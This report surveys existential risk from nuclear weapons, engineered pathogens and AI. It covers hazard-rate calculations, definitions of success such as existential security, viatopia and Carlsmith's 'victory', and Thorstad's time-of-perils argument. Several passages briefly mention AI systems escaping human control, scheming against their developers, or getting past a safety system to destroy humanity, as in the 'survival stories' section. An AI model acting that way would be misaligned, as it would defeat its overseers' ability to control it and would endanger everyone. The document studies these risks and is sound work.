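# What success looks like in managing existentially dangerous technology, and how long the transition might take

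## What is existentially dangerous technology, and what transition is meant?

Existentially dangerous technology is technology that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The atomic bomb was the first candidate, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are more recent ones. People who study such technology ask whether and how humanity can bring it under lasting control, and how long the dangerous period will be.

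The study of existential risk is a young field. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that public worry about nuclear weapons began in 1945, but that John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World* was the first serious attempt to treat the risks of human extinction together. The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the inquiry in 2002 with the term "existential risk".

### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

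An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides such events into three kinds, based on the outcome humanity gets locked into. The first is extinction. The second is an unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive without civilisation, for instance as foragers in an environment too damaged for anyone to rebuild. The third is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow.

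*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains why a definition based on extinction alone, though simpler, is inadequate. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is *premature* extinction. Even that leaves out cases that look about as bad, such as a climate so altered that the Earth can support far fewer people for the rest of its history. Including such cases makes the definition harder to apply, because permanence is hard to observe. Someone living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether the regime would last forever or fall in fifty years. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on the loss of *expected* value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, so that people can classify an event without waiting to see how history turns out.

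An existential catastrophe need not be sudden or look like a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord dates a slow disaster by its point of no return, which may come long before the worst harm. It also quotes Ord's example of humanity irrevocably giving up further technological progress, which would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential far exceeded its present state. Anyone who hopes to avoid the danger by permanently renouncing technology therefore has to show that doing so would not itself be an existential catastrophe.

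Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe over a given period, such as a year, a century or all future time. It is much narrower than the risk of a global disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. Covid-19 easily met that threshold but was nowhere near existential. Nuclear weapons are harder to classify. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to his book, Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. Nuclear weapons still count as existentially dangerous because nobody can rule out such an outcome and because arsenals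 can grow.

### Dual-use technology

Most existentially dangerous technology is also useful, so abolishing it is rarely simple. European Union law, as summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, applies the term "dual-use" to items that can serve both civil and military purposes, which includes a great deal of ordinary equipment. In this report, the term refers more narrowly to technology with both valuable peaceful uses and catastrophic harmful ones.

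Nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs both use a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Engineers control the reaction in a reactor to make electricity, while weapon designers let it grow uncontrolled in a bomb.

An example from biology is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. An altered pathogen can escape from the laboratory, and the same skills could be used in a weapons programme. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord attributes most of the danger to weapons, because an escaped research strain would still be fairly close to its wild relatives, whereas someone trying to kill everyone would design a pathogen for that purpose.

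*The Precipice Revisited* describes both a benefit and a danger of AI. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when the company DeepMind applied its AlphaFold system to the problem and published 200 million. But language models also make it easier for a malicious person to learn how to engineer a pathogen. Ord observes that very few people want to do so, but the chance that one of them can rises as more people gain the ability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have the same worry about the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology. A sufficiently capable AI system might also escape human control without anyone intending harm, a danger with no close parallel in the other two fields.

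### Where the transition begins and ends

The transition is the period between the arrival of technology that could cause an existential catastrophe and the point at which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. Ord calls this end condition existential security. It is an open question whether humanity can reach it. The view that the danger is high now but temporary is called the "time of perils".

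It is not obvious when the transition begins. For nuclear weapons, one could date it from the discovery of fission in late 1938, after which the knowledge could not be withdrawn. Few people realised then how little time was left. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but within four years he was overseeing the first reactor. One could instead date the transition from the first device, which the United States detonated on 16 July 1945 in the test code-named Trinity. Ord chooses this date, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, notes that Trinity is often recognised as the symbolic birth of the nuclear age. A third option is to date the transition from when the technology had spread. At the start of 2026, nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons between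 them, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*.

Trinity is rightly called symbolic. If a war with today's thousands of warheads has no known route to extinction, the handful of bombs that existed in 1945 had none either. Trinity led to arsenals that might be existentially dangerous, but those took many more years to build. A first-device date fits biology even less well, because no single test marks the start. Instead, the number of people who can do what once took a leading laboratory changes from year to year, as do the training and equipment they need. For AI, forecasters tend to choose a capability as the starting point. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts from the first AI that fully automates software engineering, reasoning that such a system would speed up the making of its successors.

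### State risk and step risk

Some dangers build up over time, and others come with a particular event. Most arguments about how fast to go involve this distinction, which the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows the longer that condition lasts. SIPRI estimates that nuclear-armed states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high operational alert on ballistic missiles. Each year they stay on alert brings more chances for a false alarm, misread signal or crisis, even if the previous year passed safely.

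A step risk comes from making a particular advance, however long the advance takes. Before the Trinity test, some of the atomic bomb's designers feared that its heat, greater than any before it on Earth, might ignite the hydrogen in water and set off a reaction that would burn away the oceans. They thought this unlikely but worried that their calculations had missed something. The test showed that a bomb of that kind would not ignite the oceans, so the danger did not return each following year.

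State risk is a reason to move quickly, because it lasts until we leave the dangerous condition, and leaving ten years earlier avoids ten years of exposure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, base part of their case for faster technological development on the fact that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. When the risk comes from the step itself, there is more reason for care, because delay does not add to the risk and gives people time to make the step safer. At Trinity, for example, the danger lay entirely in what the physicists did not know, and more calculation could reduce it.

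Delay has no value of its own, though. According to the EA Forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step. If nobody uses the extra years to make the step safer, it remains just as dangerous, and state risks accumulate in the meantime. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and a new technology would end it if it worked, but introducing the technology carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, so it reduces the total risk only if it brings the chance of catastrophe at the step below roughly 9%.

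This reasoning leads Bostrom to favor care with AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to his book, he judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk of creating it. But AI itself carries both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows is a step, while operating a system of a given strength is a state, because each month of use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down then means more months of exposure for the same number of steps, and the step risk stays the same unless safety research improves in the time gained.

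### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is a common measure for comparing such different dangers. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, written *H*, of 0.12. Adding probabilities in the same way would be a mistake, because a 1% chance each year would total 100% after a century and an impossible 200% after two.

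To get from one to the other, cut the period into *n* short slices, each with a chance *H*/*n* of catastrophe. The chance of surviving every slice is (1 − *H*/*n*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and as the slices get thinner this approaches e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is therefore

1 − e^(−*H*).

That comes to about 11% for Gan's example of *H* = 0.12. The correction hardly matters when *H* is small but matters a great deal over long periods.

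| Hazard rate, held constant | *H* over a century | Chance within a century | Chance within a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.18% a year | 0.18 | 16.7%, or 1 in 6 | 84% |
| 1% a year | 1 | 63% | over 99.99% |

In the middle row, *H* is calculated from Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century, which is 1 in 6. That leaves a 5 in 6 chance of survival, and e^(−*H*) equals 5/6 when *H* is about 0.182, or 0.18% a year if the risk were spread evenly.

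Ord does not think the risk is spread evenly. The largest part of the total, about 1 in 10, comes from AI. He gets that figure by multiplying a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself within a hundred years by a 20% chance that it then loses control of its future. This is a step risk, concentrated around the time when humanity creates such an intelligence. Engineered pandemics account for another 1 in 30, and nuclear war for only about 1 in 1,000. So 0.18% is an average over the century and a poor guide to the danger in any given year.

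Ord offers his figures as personal judgements of the right order of magnitude, not as measurements, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Applying that range to the total gives about 0.06% to 0.7% a year. A 2020 forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, finds even this too confident and suggests that for some of the risks the order of magnitude itself is in doubt. The size of the risk matters because the book's central claim is that humanity is in a short period of *unsustainably* high risk, as *Critical review of The Precipice* stresses in disputing Ord's figures for pandemics and AI. At 1 in 6 a century, a period of danger can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either gets out of it or succumbs. Ord accepts that at 1 in 100 a century it could last a very long time.

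Compounding also explains why Ord worries much more about technology than about asteroids and volcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 2,000 centuries. If natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so natural risk must be far lower than that. We can't make the same argument about a technology that is eighty years old, let alone one that nobody has built yet.

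### Two linked questions

Estimates of how long the transition will take can differ enormously even when people agree on the facts, because they may define its end differently. Gan models a period that lasts 18 months at full speed, based on an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Ord speaks of a period of centuries that ends when existential risk is low and will stay low. Gan's end point is a level of capability, which the world could reach while the danger is at its greatest.

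Even people who agree to define the end of the transition by the level of risk can get very different lengths from the same forecast. If the hazard rate is 1% a year today and halves every twenty years, the transition lasts about 66 years if it ends when the rate falls to 0.1% a year, and about 200 years if it ends at 0.001%.

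## What would count as success?

Ord thinks the transition would end when humanity reaches existential security. Other proposals also require fairness, the ability to find a good future, or access to the benefits of the dangerous technology. On the most modest view, the transition has no end point and risks have to be managed as they arise.

### Existential security

Ord's criterion covers every source of existential risk together. A world that had made AI safe, but where an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone, would not have reached existential security. Ord doesn't require zero risk, which he considers an impossible and perhaps harmful target. But the total risk over all future time has to be small, so he treats it as a budget that can't be replenished and that all generations must share.

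Ord divides the work into two parts. The first is preserving humanity's potential by getting out of immediate danger, which lowers risk over the next few decades. The second is protecting that potential by building lasting safeguards, so that risk stays lower after that. Ord compares this to putting out the latest fire and then making changes so that fire never again poses a serious threat. The world could do one without the other. For example, if two rival powers agreed to put a weapon away for twenty years, they would preserve humanity's potential for that long but do very little to protect it.

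Ord thinks humanity can protect itself without knowing every danger in advance, as long as it takes each new risk seriously from the start and either manages or avoids it.

Existential security is the first of three phases in his plan. The second is a "long reflection" on what humanity should do with its future, and the third is the attempt to do it. A secure world could therefore be poor or unjust, as long as it could still improve.

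### Fair shares and good government

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) asks what policy should aim for if superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work, arrives this century. The paper assumes this arrival without arguing for it. It avoids choosing a moral theory by looking for changes in priorities that would make sense from many moral starting points. For example, however much weight someone gives to economic equality today, the special circumstances of superintelligence may be a reason to give it more, or less. The paper calls this method a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a set of arrows that give a direction at every point in a space.

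They list twelve desiderata, or desirable features, in four groups. The first item in the efficiency group is progress, meaning that the world should eventually get safe superintelligence, and soon enough for people now alive to benefit. The group also includes techniques that make AI behave as intended, and a path that avoids chaos and conflict. Its remaining item is "conditional stabilization", which means that somebody must be able to take drastic measures in time if the world would otherwise destroy itself through a failure to cooperate.

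On allocation, their main concern is that everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to it too, so fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. That share could cost very little. Paying every person $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, which they consider plausible after superintelligence. At that level of wealth, it would matter enormously that a rich state gave something, but hardly matter whether it gave 0.1% or 1% of its income. They also want to limit how far wealth and power become concentrated or change hands.

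The population group concerns digital minds. If some AI systems can suffer, people could mistreat them in vast numbers without noticing. Copying also creates a political problem, because if each digital person had a vote, anyone who could pay for enough copies could win an election. Societies would have to restrict copying, deny some persons an equal vote, or let people buy votes this way.

Finally, the process group includes wise, technically informed decision-makers, the ability to act quickly across the world (or to slow the technology until institutions catch up), and adaptable rules. Rules about consent, for example, might have to change, because if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, a person's agreement would be a poor sign that the deal was fair.

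This list covers far more than safety, but it makes a poor test of success. Bostrom and colleagues give directions for improvement but don't say how much improvement would be enough. The directions can also conflict, since a body that can impose decisions on the whole world within weeks is itself a large concentration of power.

### Viatopia

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a different kind of target in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", and society can aim for one without knowing what that future looks like. MacAskill compares humanity to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to survey the land before choosing a direction. Ord's long reflection is one possible viatopia.

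MacAskill contrasts the idea with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dreadful to later readers, and he expects ours would too. He also contrasts it with what the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time without an overall goal. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which to tackle first.

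To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows the idea of "primary goods" from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal* primary goods would help a society whatever future it was aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia must also be able to choose its direction. Its people would keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, debate in ways that let better arguments win, and make decisions that help people realise what they value. These arrangements would have to be hard to overturn.

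That last condition is in tension with keeping options open. A rule that protects every future generation's freedom to choose may have to be nearly impossible to repeal, which would make it a form of lock-in itself, though a milder one than fixing the choice. Viatopia also doesn't settle MacAskill's own example of a hard priority, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. He lists both abundance and low risk but gives them no weights. The Forethought essay presents the list as provisional, so this gap may not be permanent.

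### Control of AI, with its benefits

Carlsmith (2025) sets a narrower test in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He defines "victory" as humanity avoiding loss of control to AI systems and also gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. If humanity keeps control but gives up some of those benefits, he calls the result a "costly non-failure", which is worse than victory but still worth accepting if necessary.

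Whether humanity gets either depends on how hard the problem is and how competent civilisation is. The difficulty is a fact about the world that nobody can change. For instance, ordinary training may rarely produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, or it may usually produce them. By competence, Carlsmith means the range of problems, from easy to very hard, that civilisation would get through.

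He compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and enough restraint to stand still until the way is clear. For AI, the lamp stands for progress in making systems safe, the torch for the ability to judge how dangerous a new system would be, and standing still for holding back development. Many developers are exploring at once, so one who is careless can harm the others.

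A plan that ends when AI reliably does what its operators want leaves open the large political question of who decides what superintelligence is for. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the blogger thezvi opposed handing the future over to AI, but accepted that the pressure to do so would be very strong and that, once superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way.

### Managing risk without a final state

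The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is a special transition to complete. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect people to stay in control of AI, as they have with earlier technologies. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI acting against its developers' or users' intent, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is.

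Their goal is resilience, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society expects shocks, limits the damage and keeps its main functions going, rather than trying to hold the world in a particular state. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a healthy free press and more technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also favour making AI widely available. They concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

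They also require legitimacy, arguing that a liberal democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They see estimates of existential risk from AI as a clear example of such beliefs, because forecasters' figures rest on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

The writer Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's economic effects but not their view of its dangers. He argues that AI systems develop abilities that surprise even their makers, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling a product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply with the history of computer security. When malicious programs first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds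 could bring down leading websites. Defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful, and that AI now puts under-defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

The computer security example supports resilience only against harms that a society survives. Defenders could learn from those attacks because they were still there afterwards. Nobody could put things right after an existential catastrophe, so the modest view needs a separate reason to think that AI will not cause one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe AI as transformative and call for dramatic institutional change, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. If they are right, there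 will be more time to learn from smaller failures.

| Criterion | What it requires that the others do not | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's existential security | A small total risk from all sources, over all future time | What people do with a safe world |
| The desiderata of Bostrom and colleagues | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk, and good treatment of digital minds | How much of each is enough |
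| Viatopia, from Forethought | A society able to work out and reach a near-best future | What such a society looks like in practice |
| Victory, from Carlsmith | A definite result: control of AI kept and its main benefits gained | Who holds power, and dangers other than AI |
| Resilience, from the Knight First Amendment Institute | Measures acceptable even to people who doubt the danger | Harms that leave no chance to recover |

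### A permanent surveillance state

Suppose a world government watches everyone all the time. Nobody can build a dangerous weapon, and nobody can remove the government.

Extinction is now very unlikely, but Ord would not necessarily call this world secure. If the regime has permanently destroyed humanity's potential, it is one of his unrecoverable dystopias, however low the risk of extinction. A milder regime, under which people could still learn and prosper, might meet his criterion. Applying that criterion therefore requires judging what humanity could have become, as well as estimating risk.

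Bostrom and colleagues accept intensive global surveillance as a possible form of stabilization only if catastrophe would follow without it. This is in line with Bostrom's argument that some future technology might make it easy to devastate civilization. They also warn that automated surveillance could let a regime rule without support from the public or even from a wider elite. By their standard, a surveillance state that outlasted the danger would not count as success.

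A society under constant surveillance would fail as a viatopia from the beginning, because its people could not easily debate their values or change direction. On the modest view, mass surveillance is one of the harms to prevent, since the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists it among the serious risks from AI.

It could count as a victory in Carlsmith's sense if the government controlled its AI and gained the benefits. Carlsmith does not recommend this. He warns that preparing for the very worst case, such as a discovery that lets anyone turn an old phone into a superintelligence able to take over the world, could lead people to accept highly coercive central government. But his definition covers control over AI but not control over people, so it cannot be the whole test of success.

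### A permanent ban

Suppose every country agrees never to build superintelligence and keeps its word. This outcome is a costly non-failure in Carlsmith's sense, but it does worse by the other criteria. The ban rules out the safe superintelligence that Bostrom and colleagues eventually want, along with medical advances that might save people now alive from dying of old age. A ban that later generations could lift might be part of a viatopia, but a permanent one closes off too many futures. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the ban restricts everyone's freedom because of a danger that many reasonable people doubt.

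Ord's warning about renouncing all further technological progress may not apply to renouncing superintelligence alone. That depends on how much of its potential humanity could achieve without superintelligence, which nobody knows.

The ban would also have to last. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers what it would take to protect humanity for a few thousand years. Governments could allow current systems and forbid stronger ones, but the line between them is fuzzy. They could forbid machine learning altogether, or even outlaw programming languages. Each broader ban would be easier to define but would require giving up more. The paper cites cases in which disasters turned people against a technology, as the *Hindenburg* did with airships, but notes that none has yet shaped a technology's development over a thousand years. A ban that is likely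 to collapse within a century or two is better understood as a way to gain time than as an end to the transition.

### Survival by luck

The last case is a world that takes enormous risks and happens to survive. Here it helps to separate the problem from the competence of those facing it, as Carlsmith does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to control, a 30% chance that it is moderately hard and a 20% chance that it is very hard. A careless civilisation survives only if the problem is easy, so its chance is 50%. A more careful one also survives if the problem is moderately hard, so its chance is 80%. If the problem turns out to be easy, both survive and their histories may look much the same, even though the careful civilisation was much safer.

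The careless world fails Ord's criterion for success because it survived the danger without ever lowering the risk. Carlsmith would have to count the outcome as a victory if the benefits also arrived, although he thinks people should work on raising competence, the part they can influence.

Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity might survive AI into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, the science proves too difficult for anyone to build an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into such AI. In the alignment story, very powerful AI exists but its goals give it no reason to destroy us. In the oversight story, some AI systems have goals that do give them a reason to destroy us, but people reliably detect these systems and switch them off.

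If a technical plateau saved humanity, that would be survival without management, because people would have done nothing to bring the plateau about. Bans and oversight are clearly management. Alignment would count as management if developers learned to give AI safe goals, but not if the first powerful system just happened to have them.

The authors treat the four stories as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when needed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The same figures can be used to see how much of the survival would be down to management. In the 50% case humanity survives with a probability of 93.75%, of which 50 percentage points come from the technical plateau. So in more than half of the futures where humanity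 survives, the danger never arrived. Someone who gives the technical plateau only a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40% gets a lower chance of survival, 78.4%, but the plateau accounts for only about an eighth of it. (This way of dividing the credit depends on the order of the layers. A ban might have worked in some of the worlds where nature made it unnecessary.)

Other hopeful stories about AI also depend on management and luck to different degrees. The United States and China might agree to restrain development, or a single national project might have a long enough lead to spend time on safety. Both are managed routes, though luck would help. Luck would matter more if the first very powerful AI turned out to be safe by chance. Safety could be managed from then on if its operators used it to find reliable methods of control and governments made those methods compulsory.

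An accident could also replace luck with management by frightening governments into a ban. It would have to be large enough to persuade them but small enough for humanity to survive. AI would have to be the obvious cause, and there could be no easy fix that let development continue. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside, although they do not claim that anyone should let a given accident happen. The argument assumes that the loss of a city would lead to a lasting ban. Their own counterexample gives reason to doubt this, since cars kill over a million people a year and no country has given them up.

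Luck is even less reliable over long periods. *AI Survival Stories* considers the possibility that powerful AI systems keep trying to destroy humanity and fail every time through "incredible good luck". Humanity would need that luck at every attempt for thousands of years.

### Getting from here to there

Most published visions of a good future with advanced AI describe a stable arrangement, such as a world of many communities that anyone is free to leave, or one so rich that fighting over shares no longer makes sense. They include little or no account of the transition to it. The transition may be the most dangerous period, because AI would be growing more capable while the agreements and institutions for handling it were still incomplete. The prospect of a settlement could even add to the danger, since anyone who expected it to make the distribution of power permanent would have a reason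 to grab as much as possible beforehand.

Viatopia has this gap as well. It is a stopping place on the way to a better future, but humanity would first have to get there, and MacAskill leaves its concrete form to later essays. Bostrom and colleagues say more about how people should make decisions during the transition, but they too leave the actual policies to others. The modest view avoids the problem because it has no end state to reach, but this also means its supporters can never say that the danger is over.

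Carlsmith gives the most attention to the route to success. He lists intermediate goals, which he calls waystations, including a global pause in the most advanced AI development, AI systems that can safely do safety research, and a powerful international coalition that takes the risks seriously. He says it should be clear why reaching a good waystation makes the rest of the journey easier. A pause meets that standard only if people have a plan for using the time.

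Because his goal concerns a single technology, humanity might reach it within a few years of building the first superintelligence. Existential security could take much longer, since it also requires safeguards against whatever people or their AI systems invent next.

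## How low must the risk fall, and can it stay low?

Ord's risk budget covers all future time, so humanity cannot keep to it by making one century safe. Even a small risk becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough.

### Why a low constant risk is not enough

Ord says that cutting existential risk to 1% a century and holding it there would be an excellent start. Even then, humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, or 5% of the time *Homo sapiens* has already lasted, because an event with a 1% chance per century takes 100 centuries to happen on average.

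Ord compares this with a risk that starts at 1% and then falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90.46%.

This century is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second case the risks of all future centuries add up to only 0.1, however many centuries there are. Humanity would have a better than 90% chance of lasting until it reached a limit outside its control, such as the death of the last stars.

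### How fast the risk has to fall

In general, the chance of surviving a period is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard over that period. The chance of surviving forever is therefore above zero only if *H* stays below some fixed limit however long the period gets. This means that the risks for each future century must add up to a finite sum, and none of them can be 100%.

A falling risk does not always meet this condition. Let century *n* carry a risk of 1/(100 + *n*), counting from *n* = 0. Like Ord's example, this starts at 1% and falls towards zero. The chance of surviving century *n* is (99 + *n*)/(100 + *n*), so the chance of surviving every century up to century *N* is

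99/100 × 100/101 × 101/102 × … × (99 + *N*)/(100 + *N*) = 99/(100 + *N*),

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance is down to a half after 99 centuries. By century 9,800 it is 1%, although the risk in that century is only about 0.01%. It tends to zero as *N* grows, so catastrophe is as good as certain in the end.

The philosopher David Thorstad told EA Forum readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that in most models the risk has to fall at least exponentially, as it does in Ord's example. The finite-sum condition is less strict. A risk of 1/(10 + *n*)² also starts at 1% and eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, yet it leaves a 90% chance of never failing.

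Existential security requires the sum of the risks across all centuries to be small as well as finite. If the risk starts at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never failing is about 17%. If it halves each century, the chance is about 70%, and this century accounts for about half of the summed risk.

A tiny constant risk could be good enough if the future has an end. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. But a 90% chance of lasting even a billion years requires a risk of about 1 in 100 million per century. Ord puts natural risk alone at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity a million years on average. Humanity would therefore fail to reach a billion years even if it gave up all dangerous technology, unless it kept enough technology to protect itself from nature.

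### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the 1990s, he imagined that intelligent life on many planets might discover science and very quickly gain the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations would limit their use of that power and get through the time of perils, while others would perish. Sagan thought humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise.

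The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) traces the general idea to both Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit's claim was that we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. This is slightly different, because a century could be influential without being dangerous, for example if it settled which values would prevail. Ord combines the two ideas in *The Precipice*, and in 2020 he estimated about a three-quarters chance that we live at such a hinge.

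A risk of 1 in 6 per century cannot last long, but a catastrophe could be what ends it. The time of perils hypothesis therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to fall before humanity dies out.

Ord gives reasons why the risk might fall over time. The supply of new dangers may be limited, because technology may reach a point where there are none left to invent. A good institution or a better understanding of the risks can also protect many later centuries, so a constant level of effort might keep lowering the risk. Sagan suggested settling other planets, since a civilisation spread across many is harder to destroy.

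The researcher Carl Shulman thinks advanced technology, particularly AI, could also help reduce the risk and keep it low. He expects cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation to make civilisation immune to biological threats, and local production to help industry recover from disruption. AI that shares our goals could block AI that doesn't, and could police treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity will more likely than not reach such a robust state.

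### Thorstad's argument

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) argues that higher existential risk usually doesn't make reducing it more valuable unless the danger is temporary, though many people assume it does. He starts with a simple model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk, *r*, and every catastrophe is an extinction.

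Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing any later risk. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets the value of this century, *v*, and then faces a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, exactly as before. Those two amounts add up to *v*/*r*, so the gain is

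*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk *r* cancels out. When *r* is high, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is more likely to save humanity, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely gains one century's worth.

That is still a great deal, since it is the value of everyone's life for a hundred years, but it is far from astronomical. An action that cut the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of that value, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

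He then changes the assumptions to see whether the result still holds. If the action cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when *r* is high, because the future it helps secure is shorter. If centuries become more valuable, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the gain rises to *fv*/*r*. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth 50 centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century if it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable, even cutting a 20% risk by nine-tenths in every century, forever, would gain only 45 centuries' worth.

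A time of perils can change the result completely. Let the risk be 20% per century for *N* centuries and much lower after that. Thorstad's formula for the gain is

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) × *V*,

where *V* is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period, which is never more than one century's worth. The second is the value gained by being more likely to reach safety. With *f* = 1, so that this century's risk disappears, the gains in centuries' worth of value are as follows.

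| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 83 | 28 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 270 | 30 | 1.0 |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, removing the first century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 80%. If the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, a safe future is worth 9,999 centuries, so the 16-point increase is worth about 1,600. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, removing the first century's risk raises the chance of reaching safety only from 1.15% to 1.44%, which is worth about 29 centuries. The gain within the dangerous period adds about one more.

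Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

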